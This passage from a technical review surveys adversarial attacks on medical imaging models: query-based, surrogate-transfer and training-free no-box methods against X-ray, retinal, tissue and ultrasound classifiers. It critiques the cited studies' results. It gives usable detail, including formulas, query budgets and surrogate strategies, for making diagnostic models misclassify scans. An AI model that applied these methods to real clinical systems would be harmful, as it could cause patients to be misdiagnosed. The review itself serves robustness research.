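Most of the patterns caused false alarms. On X-rays, they made all three models label nearly everything as pneumonia, which is why the rates there stay near 50%. Patterns aimed at one class showed the same imbalance. Those aimed at "pneumonia" produced that label on 92% to 98% of X-rays. Those aimed at "normal" reached 97% on VGG16, but did no better than random patterns on ResNet-50 and only a little better on Inception V3. No pattern made the OCT models label more scans as normal. An attacker trying to hide disease would therefore have had little success on most of these models.

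Koga and Takemoto suggest that unbalanced data may be part of the reason, since most of their skin images showed ordinary moles. That can't explain the OCT and X-ray results, where the classes were equal in size. Their other explanation, that outputs carry less information than gradients, fits better, because Hirano and colleagues used gradients to get most X-rays classified as "normal".

The paper says that its method needs a small number of queries but gives no total, and its settings suggest that the number is large. The program ran for up to 5,000 rounds and tried one or two changes per round, submitting the whole set of images for each try. A full run would therefore take 5 to 10 million queries for 1,000 skin images, or 1 to 2 million for 200 X-rays. Smaller sets need fewer queries but work less well. With 100 skin images, the patterns still changed more than half the answers on two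 of the three models, but only about 30% on ResNet-50.

Their better argument is that the attacker has to send these queries only once. If the attack is used on a million images, 10 million queries average out to ten per image. But the attacker has to send them all to the same model, which would give a hospital plenty of time to notice.

### Attacks on outlines

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so each query returns thousands of labels. *DEAttack* (Cui, Chang and colleagues, 2021) used differential evolution to change a small number of pixels until the model's outline was wrong. According to Dong and colleagues, altering 1% of the pixels was enough, and choosing sensitive regions and colours in advance made the search easier. Cui and colleagues report better results than gradient-based attacks, which is surprising because those attacks have more information. But gradient-based attacks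 make small changes to every pixel, which is a different task from making large changes to a few.

Li and colleagues (2022) attacked X-ray segmentation with an improved version of the square attack, a random search that alters square patches of an image. Dong and colleagues say that the improved version narrows the search to a small area and needs only "a few queries", but they don't give a number.

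*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (Dietrich and McShannon, 2026) tests two black-box attacks on 31 nodules. The attacker sees only the outline that the model draws around a thyroid nodule and may send 500 queries per clip, in 50 rounds of ten candidates. One attack adds noise that resembles ultrasound speckle, mostly near the edge of the outline. The other shifts the wave patterns that make up the texture of the image. Both can work within 500 queries because they search over only a few quantities, such as the strength and width of the noise.

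The speckle attack cut the average Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the texture attack cut it to 0.65. The drop from the speckle attack ranged from 0.04 to 0.78 across clips.

Their design leaves two doubts about how strong these attacks are. The search minimizes the Dice score against the radiologist's outline, which a real attacker might not have, although the model's own outline of the unaltered image could serve instead. They also don't compare the attacks with speckle noise applied at random. Random noise considerably impaired one of the brain-scan models that Paschali and colleagues tested, so some of the damage here may not be due to the queries.

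The speckle attack also changed some pixel values by about 0.27 on the 0–1 scale, yet its images scored 0.94 on a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical. The texture attack changed pixel values by at most 0.09, but its images scored 0.82. Bortsova and colleagues' warning against judging visibility from the pixel budget seems to apply to ultrasound too.

### Which attacks need probabilities?

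Many of these experiments assume that the attacker can read numbers that a clinical product may not display.

| Attack | Output it uses | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Tsai and colleagues, one pixel | Confidence scores | Up to about 10,000 per image |
| Byra and colleagues, scanner settings | Probability of disease | About 70 per image, estimated |
| Koga and Takemoto, universal pattern | Probabilities of all classes | 1 to 10 million per pattern, estimated |
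| Dietrich and McShannon, thyroid outline | Outline only | 500 per clip |

The breast ultrasound attack needs only the model's predicted labels. Dong and colleagues describe medical black-box attacks in general as using output probabilities, which is true of the attacks by Cui, Li and Wang and their colleagues. Koga and Takemoto defend the assumption that attackers can see these probabilities, arguing that confidence scores help people decide whether to trust a classifier, particularly in healthcare. They leave universal attacks that use only labels to later work.

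Hiding the probabilities would stop some of these methods as written, but an attacker might be able to adapt them. Byra and colleagues' attack needs the loss to work out which way to move each setting. But it has only three settings, so an attacker who saw only the label could try all eight combinations of their highest and lowest values. Koga and Takemoto's program could use the number of images that change label in each round as its score, though this would be cruder than the average probability.

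## How can an attack work without a single query?

A no-box attacker usually works on a surrogate, a model for the same task that they download or train themselves. They run FGSM or PGD on it as if it were the target, then submit the altered image. The attack succeeds only if the image transfers, meaning it also fools the target, and the attacker cannot check this beforehand.

### What a surrogate has to get right

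A surrogate for the three-pixel model only needs weights with the right signs. One with the weights (1, -5, 2) gives the same pattern as the target's own weights, (2, -3, 4), so its attack works just as well. If one sign is wrong, the attack fails. With ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, the results are:

| Wrong sign in the surrogate | Change to the image | Target's score | Target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
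| None | (-0.03, +0.03, -0.03) | -0.07 | Healthy |
| First | (+0.03, +0.03, -0.03) | 0.05 | Diseased |
| Second | (-0.03, -0.03, -0.03) | 0.11 | Diseased |
| Third | (-0.03, +0.03, +0.03) | 0.17 | Diseased |

The third weight is the largest, so an error there weakens the attack the most. The score falls by 0.03 instead of 0.27.

A larger budget can make up for some errors. If the first sign is wrong, any budget above 0.04 still changes the diagnosis, but if the third sign is wrong, the attacker would need more than 0.2, a fifth of the brightness range.

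An attack on a full-size image can still work when the surrogate is wrong about thousands of pixels. If the 50,176 weights in the earlier linear model are all the same size, one brightness step in the right direction at every pixel lowers the score by 1.97. If the surrogate has the wrong sign for a quarter of the pixels, the changes at those 12,544 pixels cancel out the changes at as many correct ones, and the score falls by about 0.98. The attacker then needs two brightness steps instead of one to take a probability of 0.87 below 0.5.

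The usual explanation for transfer is that models trained separately on the same task learn similar decision boundaries. Suppose a surrogate for the three-pixel model has weights (3, -2, 5) and a bias of -2, and gives the patient the same score as the target, 0.20. An attacker who changes each pixel in the right direction crosses the surrogate's boundary when the change reaches 0.020 per pixel, and the target's at 0.022. The boundaries are much closer to each other than to the image, so a change that goes well past one also crosses the other, though a change of 0.021 fools only the surrogate. Bortsova and colleagues cite measurements by Tramèr and colleagues, who found that the boundaries of deep networks are, on average, closer to each other than to the images.

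A surrogate can give the same diagnosis as the target and still be useless for an attack, as the retrained three-pixel model with the reversed third weight would be.

### Surrogates for retinal, X-ray and tissue models

According to Bortsova and colleagues, every earlier transfer study on medical images that they knew of had trained the surrogate on the same data as the target, including the experiments by Paschali and colleagues on skin images and brain scans. An attacker can't do this when the developer trains on private scans, so the team measured how much sharing training data matters.

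They used three public collections:

- 88,702 retinal photographs, for detecting retinopathy that needs referral
- 112,120 chest X-rays, for 14 findings
- 327,680 small images of lymph-node tissue, for detecting the spread of breast cancer

After setting aside test images, they split the rest of each collection in half, with no patient in both halves. They trained two architectures, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked them with untargeted FGSM and PGD. In the main experiments, the attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.02 on the -1 to 1 scale, or about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255.

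Any change to an image could lower a model's accuracy just by adding noise. As a control, the team shuffled each attack's pixel changes among the pixels, which keeps their sizes but destroys the pattern. FGSM reduced the AUC of the retinal models from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled version reduced it only to 0.85. On X-rays and tissue, the shuffled changes had no measurable effect at this budget. At 0.06, three times the budget, they reduced the retinal AUC to 0.73, so some of the damage from larger attacks comes from ordinary noise.

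PGD is usually the stronger attack when the attacker has the target's gradients, but here it did no better than FGSM. PGD reduced the retinal AUC to 0.56, while FGSM reduced it to 0.44, and the two were about equal on X-rays and tissue. One possible reason is that PGD adapts to details of the surrogate that the target doesn't share. The three-pixel model shows how this could happen if the surrogate has the extra component that made FGSM fail and the target doesn't. PGD's final image, (0.47, 0.41, 0.27), then scores -0.01 on the target, while FGSM's image, which fails on the surrogate, scores -0.07 on the target.

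### When both models start from the same photographs

The team started some models from random weights and others from weights pretrained on ImageNet, and trained the target and surrogate on the same half of the medical data. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over the two attacks and two architectures.

| Target | Surrogate | Architecture | Retina | X-ray | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
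| Pretrained | No attack | – | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | Same | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Pretrained | Pretrained | Different | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Pretrained | Random start | Same | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Random start | No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random start | Random start | Same | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Random start | Random start | Different | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
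| Random start | Pretrained | Same | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The pretrained retinal model was the most accurate without an attack, but it failed completely when the surrogate was also pretrained. A pretrained surrogate reduced its AUC to 0.24 even with the other architecture, while a randomly initialized surrogate with the right architecture only reduced it to 0.80. For this target, guessing the starting weights correctly would help an attacker more than guessing the architecture.

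Pretraining makes a model easier to attack from a surrogate that was pretrained in the same way, but not from every surrogate. An attacker can easily build a matching surrogate because the ImageNet weights are public and standard. The X-ray models showed the same pattern, but less strongly.

On tissue images, pretraining weakened the attacks, the reverse of the retinal result. When the two models shared an architecture, the attack left the target with an AUC of 0.61 if both were pretrained and 0.41 if both had random starts. When the architectures differed, the gap was smaller, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.71 respectively. A developer therefore can't assume that the retinal result applies to other kinds of image.

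On X-rays, Inception-v3 was on average more vulnerable than DenseNet-121, but it was slightly less vulnerable in most of the tissue experiments.

### Surrogates trained on other patients

The next experiment used only models with random starts. The target learned from one half of the data, and the surrogate learned from the same half, the other half, or half of the other half. Target AUCs were:

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's data | Retina | X-ray | Tissue |
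|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | Same images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | Other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Other patients, half as many | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Same images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Other patients, half as many | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, training it on different patients weakened the attack on all three tasks, most of all on tissue. When the architectures differed, changing the patients made a substantial difference only on retinal images. The two disadvantages don't simply add up, because a second mismatch takes less away from an attack that is already weak.

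For retinal images, cutting the surrogate's training set from 39,028 to 19,514 photographs made the attack much weaker, raising the target's AUC under attack from 0.56 to 0.75. When the surrogate also used the other architecture, the target's AUC was 0.80, close to its unattacked 0.86. For tissue images, halving the data didn't weaken the attack, perhaps because the smaller set still had more than 70,000 images.

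These surrogates were trained on images of different patients, but from the same collection as the target's. A surrogate trained on images from different scanners and hospitals would probably match the target less closely, so the table may understate the effect of private data.

### Targets trained on few images

Hospitals and small companies often have much less data than this, so the team trained the target models on a tenth of one half of the data (3,906 retinal images, 3,989 X-rays and about 15,000 tissue images). It trained the attacker's surrogate models on all of the other half.

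The attack barely affected target models trained from random initial weights. The retinal model's AUC fell from 0.61 to 0.60, the X-ray model's from 0.64 to 0.63, and the tissue model's from 0.81 to 0.78 when the architectures matched. The first two results are not very reassuring because both models performed poorly even before the attack. The tissue result is more convincing because that model worked fairly well and still lost little.

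Pretraining made the small retinal model useful, with an AUC of 0.88, but also made it vulnerable. Attacks built on a pretrained surrogate of the same architecture reduced its AUC to 0.13, and those built on a surrogate of the other architecture reduced it to 0.45, although the attacker had none of the target's images. This is probably the most worrying result in the study, because medical imaging models often combine a small private dataset with a public pretrained network. The pretrained X-ray and tissue models lost much less accuracy against surrogates of the same architecture, with AUC falling from 0.69 to 0.58 and from 0.79 to 0.73.

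### Why pretraining might help transfer

Bortsova and colleagues think that pretraining brings the two models' decision boundaries closer together. One possible reason they give is that pretrained networks with the same architecture start with identical weights, so they may end up with similar ones. This can't be the full explanation, because pretraining also helped attacks between Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, which can't share starting weights.

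The other explanation is that the models keep some of the features they learned from photographs. The main evidence is that the more pretraining improved accuracy, the more it increased transfer. Pretraining raised the unattacked AUC by 0.08 on retinal images and 0.03 on X-rays but not at all on tissue. The team reasons that a network that benefits more from its photographic features will also retain more of them.

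Three tasks are not much evidence for a correlation, and one of the small-data results doesn't fit it. For tissue models trained on few images, pretraining lowered the AUC on unattacked images from 0.81 to 0.79 but slightly increased transfer. Comparing the networks' internal features directly would be a better test than inferring them from accuracy.

The advice to avoid standard components and keep the design confidential assumes that developers can accept the loss of accuracy. On the small retinal dataset, the AUC would fall from 0.88 to 0.61.

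### LatAtk and the lesion

If different models look at the same part of an image, an attack that disrupts what they see there should transfer better. This is the idea behind LatAtk, the 2025 attack by Li and colleagues that keeps its changes inside the lesion. The team trains its generator on the surrogate to minimize a loss made of three parts:

-L_class - L_map + 0.5 × L_texture

L_class is the surrogate's ordinary loss on the altered image. L_map measures how much the attack has changed the surrogate's class activation map, which shows the regions that count most towards the correct diagnosis. The map combines the grids of values in the surrogate's last convolutional layer, weighting each grid by how strongly it affects the score for that diagnosis. L_texture compares every pixel with its eight neighbours before and after the attack and penalizes changes in which neighbours are brighter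 than the pixel.

The team tested the attack on skin images and retinal photographs with VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet and Inception-v3, using each network in turn as the surrogate for the other three. Average success rates over those 12 pairs were:

| Task | PGD | LatAtk |
|---|---|---|
| Skin, seven diagnoses | 23% | 57% |
| Skin, benign or malignant | 34% | 38% |
| Retina, five grades | 80% | 90% |
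| Retina, two classes | 76% | 87% |

The success rates behind these averages vary widely between networks. On the seven skin diagnoses, LatAtk fooled DenseNet 86% of the time when the surrogate was ResNet-50, but only 43% when the surrogate was Inception-v3. On the two-class skin task, LatAtk had almost no advantage over PGD.

Several details make these rates hard to interpret. The paper gives the perturbation budget as both 0.01 and 0.1, which on the 0–1 scale are about 2.5 and 25 brightness steps. Its formula for success requires the surrogate, but not the target, to have classified the original image correctly, so some of the target's ordinary mistakes may count as successful attacks. The retinal models misclassified 13% to 18% of unaltered images. VMI-FGSM, one of the competing methods, also has identical success rates against ResNet-50 in the seven-diagnosis task whichever surrogate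 made the images, which seems unlikely if the team ran it on each surrogate.

The conditions also favoured transfer. All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the team seems to have trained them on the same medical images. Evidence from Bortsova and colleagues suggests that retinal models are especially vulnerable under such conditions, so the high retinal rates may be due more to the setup than to the attack. Even single-step FGSM attacks generated on VGG16 succeeded against DenseNet 91% of the time on the five-grade task.

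It is also unclear whether the attack works better because it targets the lesion. When the team removed the outline and let the generator change the whole image, the success rate fell. This is surprising, because a generator that can change any pixel could also learn to change only the lesion. The restriction may simply make training easier. The outline's role is even less clear for the retinal images, because the paper describes training the outlining network only on skin lesions.

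### Building a surrogate from 20 images

All the surrogates so far were trained on thousands of medical images. A strict no-box attacker has only a few, and an ordinary classifier trained on them memorizes the images without learning much about the classes. In their 2020 no-box paper, Li and colleagues (not the team behind LatAtk) replaced the classifier with an autoencoder, a network that takes in an image and outputs another.

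A plain autoencoder learns to redraw its input, for which it doesn't need to know what distinguishes one class from another. The team therefore tried three harder tasks:

- restoring an image that they had rotated
- reassembling an image that they had cut into four tiles and shuffled
- drawing the same chosen picture, or prototype, for every image of a class

The third approach worked best. With ten training images from each of two classes, the network would have to draw prototype A for every image in the first class and prototype B for every image in the second, so it would need to tell the classes apart. Because it has to produce a whole picture instead of a single label, it is also less able to rely on one accidental detail.

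An attack on this network tries to make it draw the wrong prototype. For an image of class A, let a be the squared distance between the network's drawing and prototype A, and b the squared distance to prototype B. The attacker raises the loss

-ln[e^(-a) / (e^(-a) + e^(-b))]

If a = 1 and b = 3, the drawing is closer to the correct prototype and the loss is 0.13. An alteration that makes both distances 2 raises the loss to 0.69, the value at which the network favours neither class. The attack follows the gradient of this loss for 200 steps. Another 100 steps then push the values inside the network further in the direction found in the first 200.

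The team also tested the method on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service. Each attack used ten face photographs, with a budget of 0.1 on the 0–1 scale. The service's accuracy fell from 100% to 15.40%, about as low as with attacks crafted on a fully trained face-recognition model. The method needs little data but more computing time, because it trains a new surrogate for each image it alters, for up to 15,000 steps.

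These experiments used everyday photographs and faces. Dong and colleagues warn that methods for such images are difficult to carry over directly to medicine, where the images, datasets and tasks are different. The prototypes could be a problem because, while pictures of two unrelated objects differ almost everywhere, a chest X-ray with a small pneumothorax may look much like a healthy one. The network could then reproduce either prototype closely without learning the difference that matters for the diagnosis.

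### A pattern that needs no training

In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks with Training-free Hybrid Image Transformation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that a method that must collect images and train a surrogate is no-box only "in a loose sense". Their own method uses no model and no images other than the one it alters. It relies on the observation that the early layers of image networks respond mainly to edges and texture.

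The attack replaces some of the image's fine detail with the detail of a simple drawing, such as tiled concentric circles. If G(x) is a blurred copy of the image and p is the drawing, the altered image is

x' = G(x) + [p - G(p)]

with every pixel then brought back to within ε of its original value. Blurring removes fine detail, so p - G(p) is the detail of the drawing alone. The same drawing works for any image, which makes the attack almost instant.

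On 10,000 everyday photographs, the attack fooled ten networks 98.13% of the time on average, compared with 68.74% for the best earlier no-box method, according to Zhang and colleagues. It could change each pixel by up to 25.5 on the 0–255 scale, ten times the limit Bortsova and colleagues used, and a regular pattern of that strength could be easy to see on the smooth, dark areas of an X-ray. The networks also sorted images into 1,000 classes, so simply obscuring the texture could lead to many different wrong answers.

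### Removing detail from scans

A related attack on medical images only removes detail. In *How Resilient Are Deep Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis?*, Maliamanis, Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022) convert an image into numbers called moments. Each moment measures the strength of one fixed pattern in the image, from broad shading at low orders to fine detail at high ones. They then discard all moments above a chosen order and rebuild the image from the rest.

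For a 299-by-299 X-ray, keeping orders 0 to 80 retains 81 × 81 = 6,561 of 89,401 moments, or about 7%. The result still looks similar to the original, with a structural similarity index (SSIM) of 91%, where 100% means identical.

| Highest order kept | SSIM | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-169 | Inception-ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 99% | 94% | 98% | 97% | 97% |
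| 200 | 99% | 99% | 93% | 92% | 93% | 97% |
| 120 | 95% | 97% | 89% | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| 80 | 91% | 83% | 81% | 56% | 69% | 87% |
| 40 | 82% | 54% | 41% | 42% | 33% | 60% |

The percentages under the model names are accuracies at classifying chest X-rays as normal, COVID-19 or viral pneumonia. A model that still gets 99% right at order 200 may get only 54% right at order 40.

This comes close to a strict no-box test on medical images, because making the altered image requires no surrogate, training data or queries. The attacker still has to choose an order. Maliamanis and colleagues tried many and printed those they considered most significant, so they didn't choose in advance the orders that gave the largest accuracy losses. But an attacker could choose sensibly without the target's outputs. On X-rays, removing more detail almost always lowered accuracy further, so the attacker could remove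 as much as still looked acceptable. An attacker who required an SSIM of at least 90% would choose order 80 from the table, and average accuracy would fall from 97% to 75%.

The tissue results are less clear. The test set had only 60 images, so each image counted for 1.7 percentage points, and two of the five models did better at order 100 than at order 140. The team also tested a network that outlines cell nuclei. At order 80, the overlap between its outlines and the correct ones fell from 75% to 70%.

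The claim that the attack beats transferred FGSM and PGD needs some caution, because those attacks were generated using models trained on an unrelated dataset. Attacks generated using a surrogate trained on X-rays would have been a much stronger baseline.

This may not count as an adversarial attack. It has no perturbation budget, and the fine detail it removes may include signs that a radiologist needs. SSIM can't show whether the true diagnosis is still visible, and the study didn't have radiologists check. The attacker also can't choose which wrong diagnosis the model gives.

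### Watermarks

A hospital may hide patient details in a scan's pixel values as a watermark, so that it can later verify where the scan came from. Apostolidis and Papakostas (2022), in *Digital Watermarking as an Adversarial Attack on Medical Image Analysis*, tested whether such a watermark alone could mislead a diagnostic model. Their watermarks change image moments that describe one part of the image, so the change stays local. They varied the watermark's strength, its position and the length of the hidden message.

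On chest X-rays, the strongest watermark with the longest message (1,000 bits) reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy from 96.8% to 78.7%. Two DenseNet models fell from about 96% to 82.1% and 80.3%. SSIM at that setting was 79%. The team acknowledges that the DenseNet models needed visible changes before they lost much accuracy. With a 1,000-bit watermark at the lowest strength, SSIM was 97.6% and MobileNetV2's accuracy was still 93.1%.

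The team reported results for every combination of the four strengths and ten message lengths, so they didn't tune those two settings to the target. They tuned the position, though, by testing 81 positions for each combination and reporting the one that reduced the target's accuracy most. An attacker could find that position only by running many watermarked images through the target, so the published figures describe a black-box attack by the definitions used here. A no-box attacker would have to choose the position in advance.

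This selection matters most for weak watermarks, because the worst of 81 positions would probably look slightly harmful even if watermarks had no consistent effect. At the lowest strength, DenseNet-201 lost 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points.

Apostolidis and Papakostas reply that the most damaging positions are similar within each kind of image, so an attacker could choose one beforehand. Their X-ray results partly support this. For MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-169, the most damaging position for long, strong messages was nearly always in the same area. For DenseNet-201 it varied much more, especially when the watermark was weak. Choosing the position on one model and testing it on another would show how much of the effect remains without querying the second model.

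CT scans were the most vulnerable. Even the weakest watermark with the shortest message reduced MobileNetV2's accuracy by 12.2%. The paper gives the largest loss as over 50% in the abstract but up to 41% in the conclusion.

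## How much weaker do attacks become as access shrinks?

Success rates from separate studies reflect differences in model, budget and task as well as access. To isolate the effect of access, researchers have to attack the same models and images at more than one level of access, and few medical studies do. Results from such studies can be used to calculate the share of the white-box damage that remains when access is reduced. For example, if a white-box attack cuts accuracy from 90% to 0% and a transferred attack cuts it to 45%, half of the damage remains.

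### One architecture, with and without the target's weights

Finlayson and colleagues used PGD to attack their retinopathy, pneumothorax and melanoma classifiers. Their white-box attack used the target's own gradients. For the attack they call black-box, they independently trained a second ResNet-50, used it to make the adversarial images, and then passed those images to the target. They made the images without querying the target, so the attack counts as no-box here. Both attacks took 20 steps with a budget of 0.02 (they don't give the pixel scale), and they judged the changes imperceptible.

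The white-box attack reduced accuracy to 0% on all three tasks, from 91.0% on retinal photographs, 94.9% on X-rays and 87.6% on skin images. The no-box attack reduced it to 0.01%, 15.1% and 37.9%, respectively. Its drop in accuracy was therefore almost as large as the white-box attack's on retinal photographs, 84% as large on X-rays and 57% as large on skin images.

The no-box attack lost almost none of its strength when measured by AUC, which fell to 0.002, 0.014 and 0.071, close to a full reversal of the model's rankings even on skin images. Accuracy can disagree with AUC because it depends on a threshold. If a harmless mole scores 0.4 and a melanoma scores 0.1, the model ranks the pair in the wrong order but still labels the mole correctly at a threshold of 0.5.

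The team also tried visible patches, small pictures trained to make the model assign a chosen class to any image they are pasted onto. Patches made on the surrogate reduced accuracy to 3.9%, 9.7% and 1.4%, compared with less than 1% for white-box patches. On skin images, losing access weakened the patch far less than the invisible attack. Covering part of the image explains little of the drop in accuracy, since patches cut from real images of the chosen class left accuracy between 67.5% and 92.1%.

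These conditions favoured the attacker because the surrogate shared the target's architecture and probably its pretrained starting weights and training images. Each of these helped attacks transfer in at least some of the experiments by Bortsova and colleagues.

### Ten attacks on two chest X-ray networks

In *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh (2018) trained two different architectures, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, from scratch to separate X-rays with any of 14 findings from X-rays with none. They made two versions of each network, one with max pooling, which summarizes neighbouring values by their maximum, and one with average pooling, which uses their average. They ran ten attacks on 200 test images and tested the altered images on the network used to make them ("white-box") and on the other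 network ("black-box").

Five of the ten attacks in their "white-box" group use the network's gradients. The other five need only the outputs it returns to queries, so this report classes them as black-box. Three of these add blur, reduce contrast or add noise until the label changes, and two use the output scores to search for sensitive pixels.

Accuracy on clean images was 70% to 73%. White-box gradient attacks reduced it to 0% or 1%. Among the query attacks, blur reduced it to between 3% and 6%, while the one-pixel attack had no effect. Gradient attacks generated on the other network reduced it to between 43% and 59%.

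Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues describe the attacks without gradients as almost unsuccessful, which doesn't fit their figures for blur. But they also found most of the blurred images easy to spot. The blur results are therefore better evidence of how the networks handle poor-quality images than of what an attacker can achieve through queries while keeping the changes hidden.

The transferred gradient attacks kept only 18% to 39% of their effect, much less than in the X-ray experiment by Finlayson and colleagues. The different architectures and the lack of pretraining probably account for part of this. Another part may come from the attacks' stopping rule, which enlarges the change only until the first network's label flips. After successful attacks on diseased images, the probabilities were only about 0.50 to 0.55, whereas Finlayson and colleagues' white-box attack made the target give wrong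 answers with 100% confidence. An attacker who can't query the target therefore has good reason to push images well past the first network's decision boundary.

Even these weak attacks left the networks with AUCs between 0.40 and 0.59 on the altered images, around the level of guessing. However, the attacker couldn't be sure that any particular X-ray would be misclassified.

### Gradients against queries on tissue images

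Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, compared white-box and query attacks at equal budgets. They trained three networks on slides from 897 patients to distinguish three types of kidney cancer, then attacked 450 tiles from a separate group of patients in Aachen. Two of the networks were convolutional, ResNet-50 and BiT, a related network with more parameters and more pretraining. The third was a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and learns how each relates to the others.

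At a budget of 0.0015, PGD fooled ResNet-50 on 50% of tiles, BiT on 46% and the transformer on 14%. The square attack, which uses only queries, fooled them on 24%, 16% and 3%. Its success rate was about half of PGD's on ResNet-50 but only about a fifth on the transformer. It also took 32 seconds per ResNet-50 image, compared with 2.5 for PGD.

The choice of network mattered more than access here, since an attacker with the transformer's weights succeeded less often than one who could only query ResNet-50. The abstract overstates these results when it calls transformers "orders of magnitude" more robust, because PGD succeeded 3.5 times as often on ResNet-50 as on the transformer, and the square attack about eight times as often. At a perturbation budget of 0.1, PGD fooled the two networks about equally often, at 64% and 61%.

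The budgets appear to be on the 0–1 scale. If so, 0.0015 is less than half of one brightness step, and the small-budget results apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the network.

### Two comparisons from 2026

Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest comparison by count in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, with 3,500 combinations of seven networks, seven attacks, five budgets and four image collections. Average success rates varied by collection. Against convolutional networks, they ranged from 80% to 99.5% with the target's gradients and from 53% to 95% with a surrogate. Against transformers, they were at least 99.5% with the gradients and 84.5% to 100% without them.

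Curl and colleagues attacked networks that had been trained on everyday photographs but never on the medical images, and they counted every wrong answer after the attack as a success. A network that has never learned to name skin lesions will get most of them wrong before anyone attacks it. This makes it hard to trust their results that attackers lose little without the weights and that transformers are the easiest targets, which is the opposite of what Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found. It might also explain their main finding, that success has almost no correlation with the size of the change to the image.

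One transfer method was reportedly almost as strong as a white-box attack. It combined the gradients of several networks and succeeded 92% of the time, compared with about 81% for attacks from a single surrogate. However, the combination seems to include every network in the target's family, including the target itself, in which case the attacker had white-box access.

*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the pathology-backbone study, provides a better-controlled comparison. Its UNI2-h pattern kept 84% of its effect on Virchow2 and 56% on Prov-GigaPath. The journal version also adds convolutional networks. On a different tissue collection, the same pattern cut accuracy from 93% to 47% with one of these networks and from 83% to 20% with another.

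Wang and colleagues also found that larger optimization steps kept strengthening the white-box attack on UNI2-h, but the pattern's effect on other backbones peaked at a middle step size and then declined. An attacker without query access would have to find that middle value without testing it on the target.

The journal version adds the whole-slide test that the 2025 version left to later work. The team computed a pattern on the image encoder inside SlideChat, a system that answers questions about whole slides. Overall accuracy fell only from 54.2% to 49.1%, though accuracy on one task, predicting oestrogen-receptor status, fell from 79.3% to 60.6%. Attacking with the encoder's weights did much less damage here than in the tile experiments.

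### The results side by side

| Study and target | Setting | Budget | Data overlap | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finlayson and colleagues: retina, X-ray, skin | White-box | 0.02, scale not given | No surrogate | Accuracy 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The same models | No-box | 0.02, scale not given | Probably the same images | Accuracy 0.01%, 15%, 38% |
| Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues: X-ray, gradient attacks | White-box | No common limit | No surrogate | Accuracy 0–1% |
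| The same networks, blur | Black-box | No common limit, often visible | No surrogate | Accuracy 3–6% |
| The same networks, gradient attacks | No-box | No common limit | Same images | Accuracy 43–59% |
| Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues: ResNet-50, BiT, transformer | White-box (PGD) | 0.0015, apparently 0–1 scale | No surrogate | 50%, 46%, 14% of tiles fooled |
| The same networks | Black-box (square attack) | 0.0015, apparently 0–1 scale | No surrogate | 24%, 16%, 3% of tiles fooled |
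| Wang and colleagues: UNI2-h | Gray-box, partial knowledge | 20 on the 0–255 scale | Same tissue collection | Accuracy 12% |
| Virchow2, Prov-GigaPath | No-box | 20 on the 0–255 scale | Same tissue collection | Accuracy 26%, 49% |
| Curl and colleagues: convolutional networks | White-box | 2/255 to 32/255, inputs from -1 to 1 | No surrogate | 80–99.5% wrong |
| The same networks | No-box | 2/255 to 32/255, inputs from -1 to 1 | Everyday photographs only | 53–95% wrong |

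Only rows from the same study can be compared, and even some of those can't. The blur row isn't comparable with the gradient rows because its changes were much easier to see. The backbone rows have different targets, so the gap between them reflects both the loss of access and how fragile each backbone is. The last two rows can't be used for any estimate, since most of the errors may have nothing to do with the attack.

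### When less access does more damage

An attacker who has the model's weights can also run a query or transfer attack, so the best available attack cannot get stronger as access shrinks. A particular white-box attack can still be weaker than one that needs less access.

At a budget of 0.1, for example, the square attack fooled ResNet-50 on 54.9% of the tiles in the pathology study. FAB, a white-box attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, fooled it on 52.0%, or 13 fewer tiles. PGD did better than both at 64.0%. Oddly, AutoAttack, which combines all three, also scored only 54.9%. Perhaps it and the square attack were tried only on tiles that the network had classified correctly, while PGD's score also counted changes to answers that were already wrong.

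The X-ray study has a larger reversal. In three of four cases, local search, one of the query attacks, did more damage to the network it hadn't queried than to the one it had. NASNet-Large with average pooling stayed at its clean accuracy of 72% when local search queried it directly, but fell to 38% on images made by querying the other network. The paper doesn't explain this. Local search's visible changes may have lowered the accuracy of the unqueried network simply by degrading the image.

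Neither reversal involves a defence, but the best-known cause of such reversals is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the model's gradients useless without making its answers much harder to change. Suppose the developer of the three-pixel model rounds each pixel to the nearest 0.05 before applying the weights. The patient's image, (0.5, 0.4, 0.3), still scores 0.20. Rounding removes any tiny change to a pixel, so every slope is zero, FGSM leaves the image as it is, and the defence seems perfect.

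A no-box attacker with an ordinary surrogate submits (0.47, 0.43, 0.27) as before. The model rounds this to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25) and gets

2(0.45) - 3(0.45) + 4(0.25) - 0.8 = -0.25

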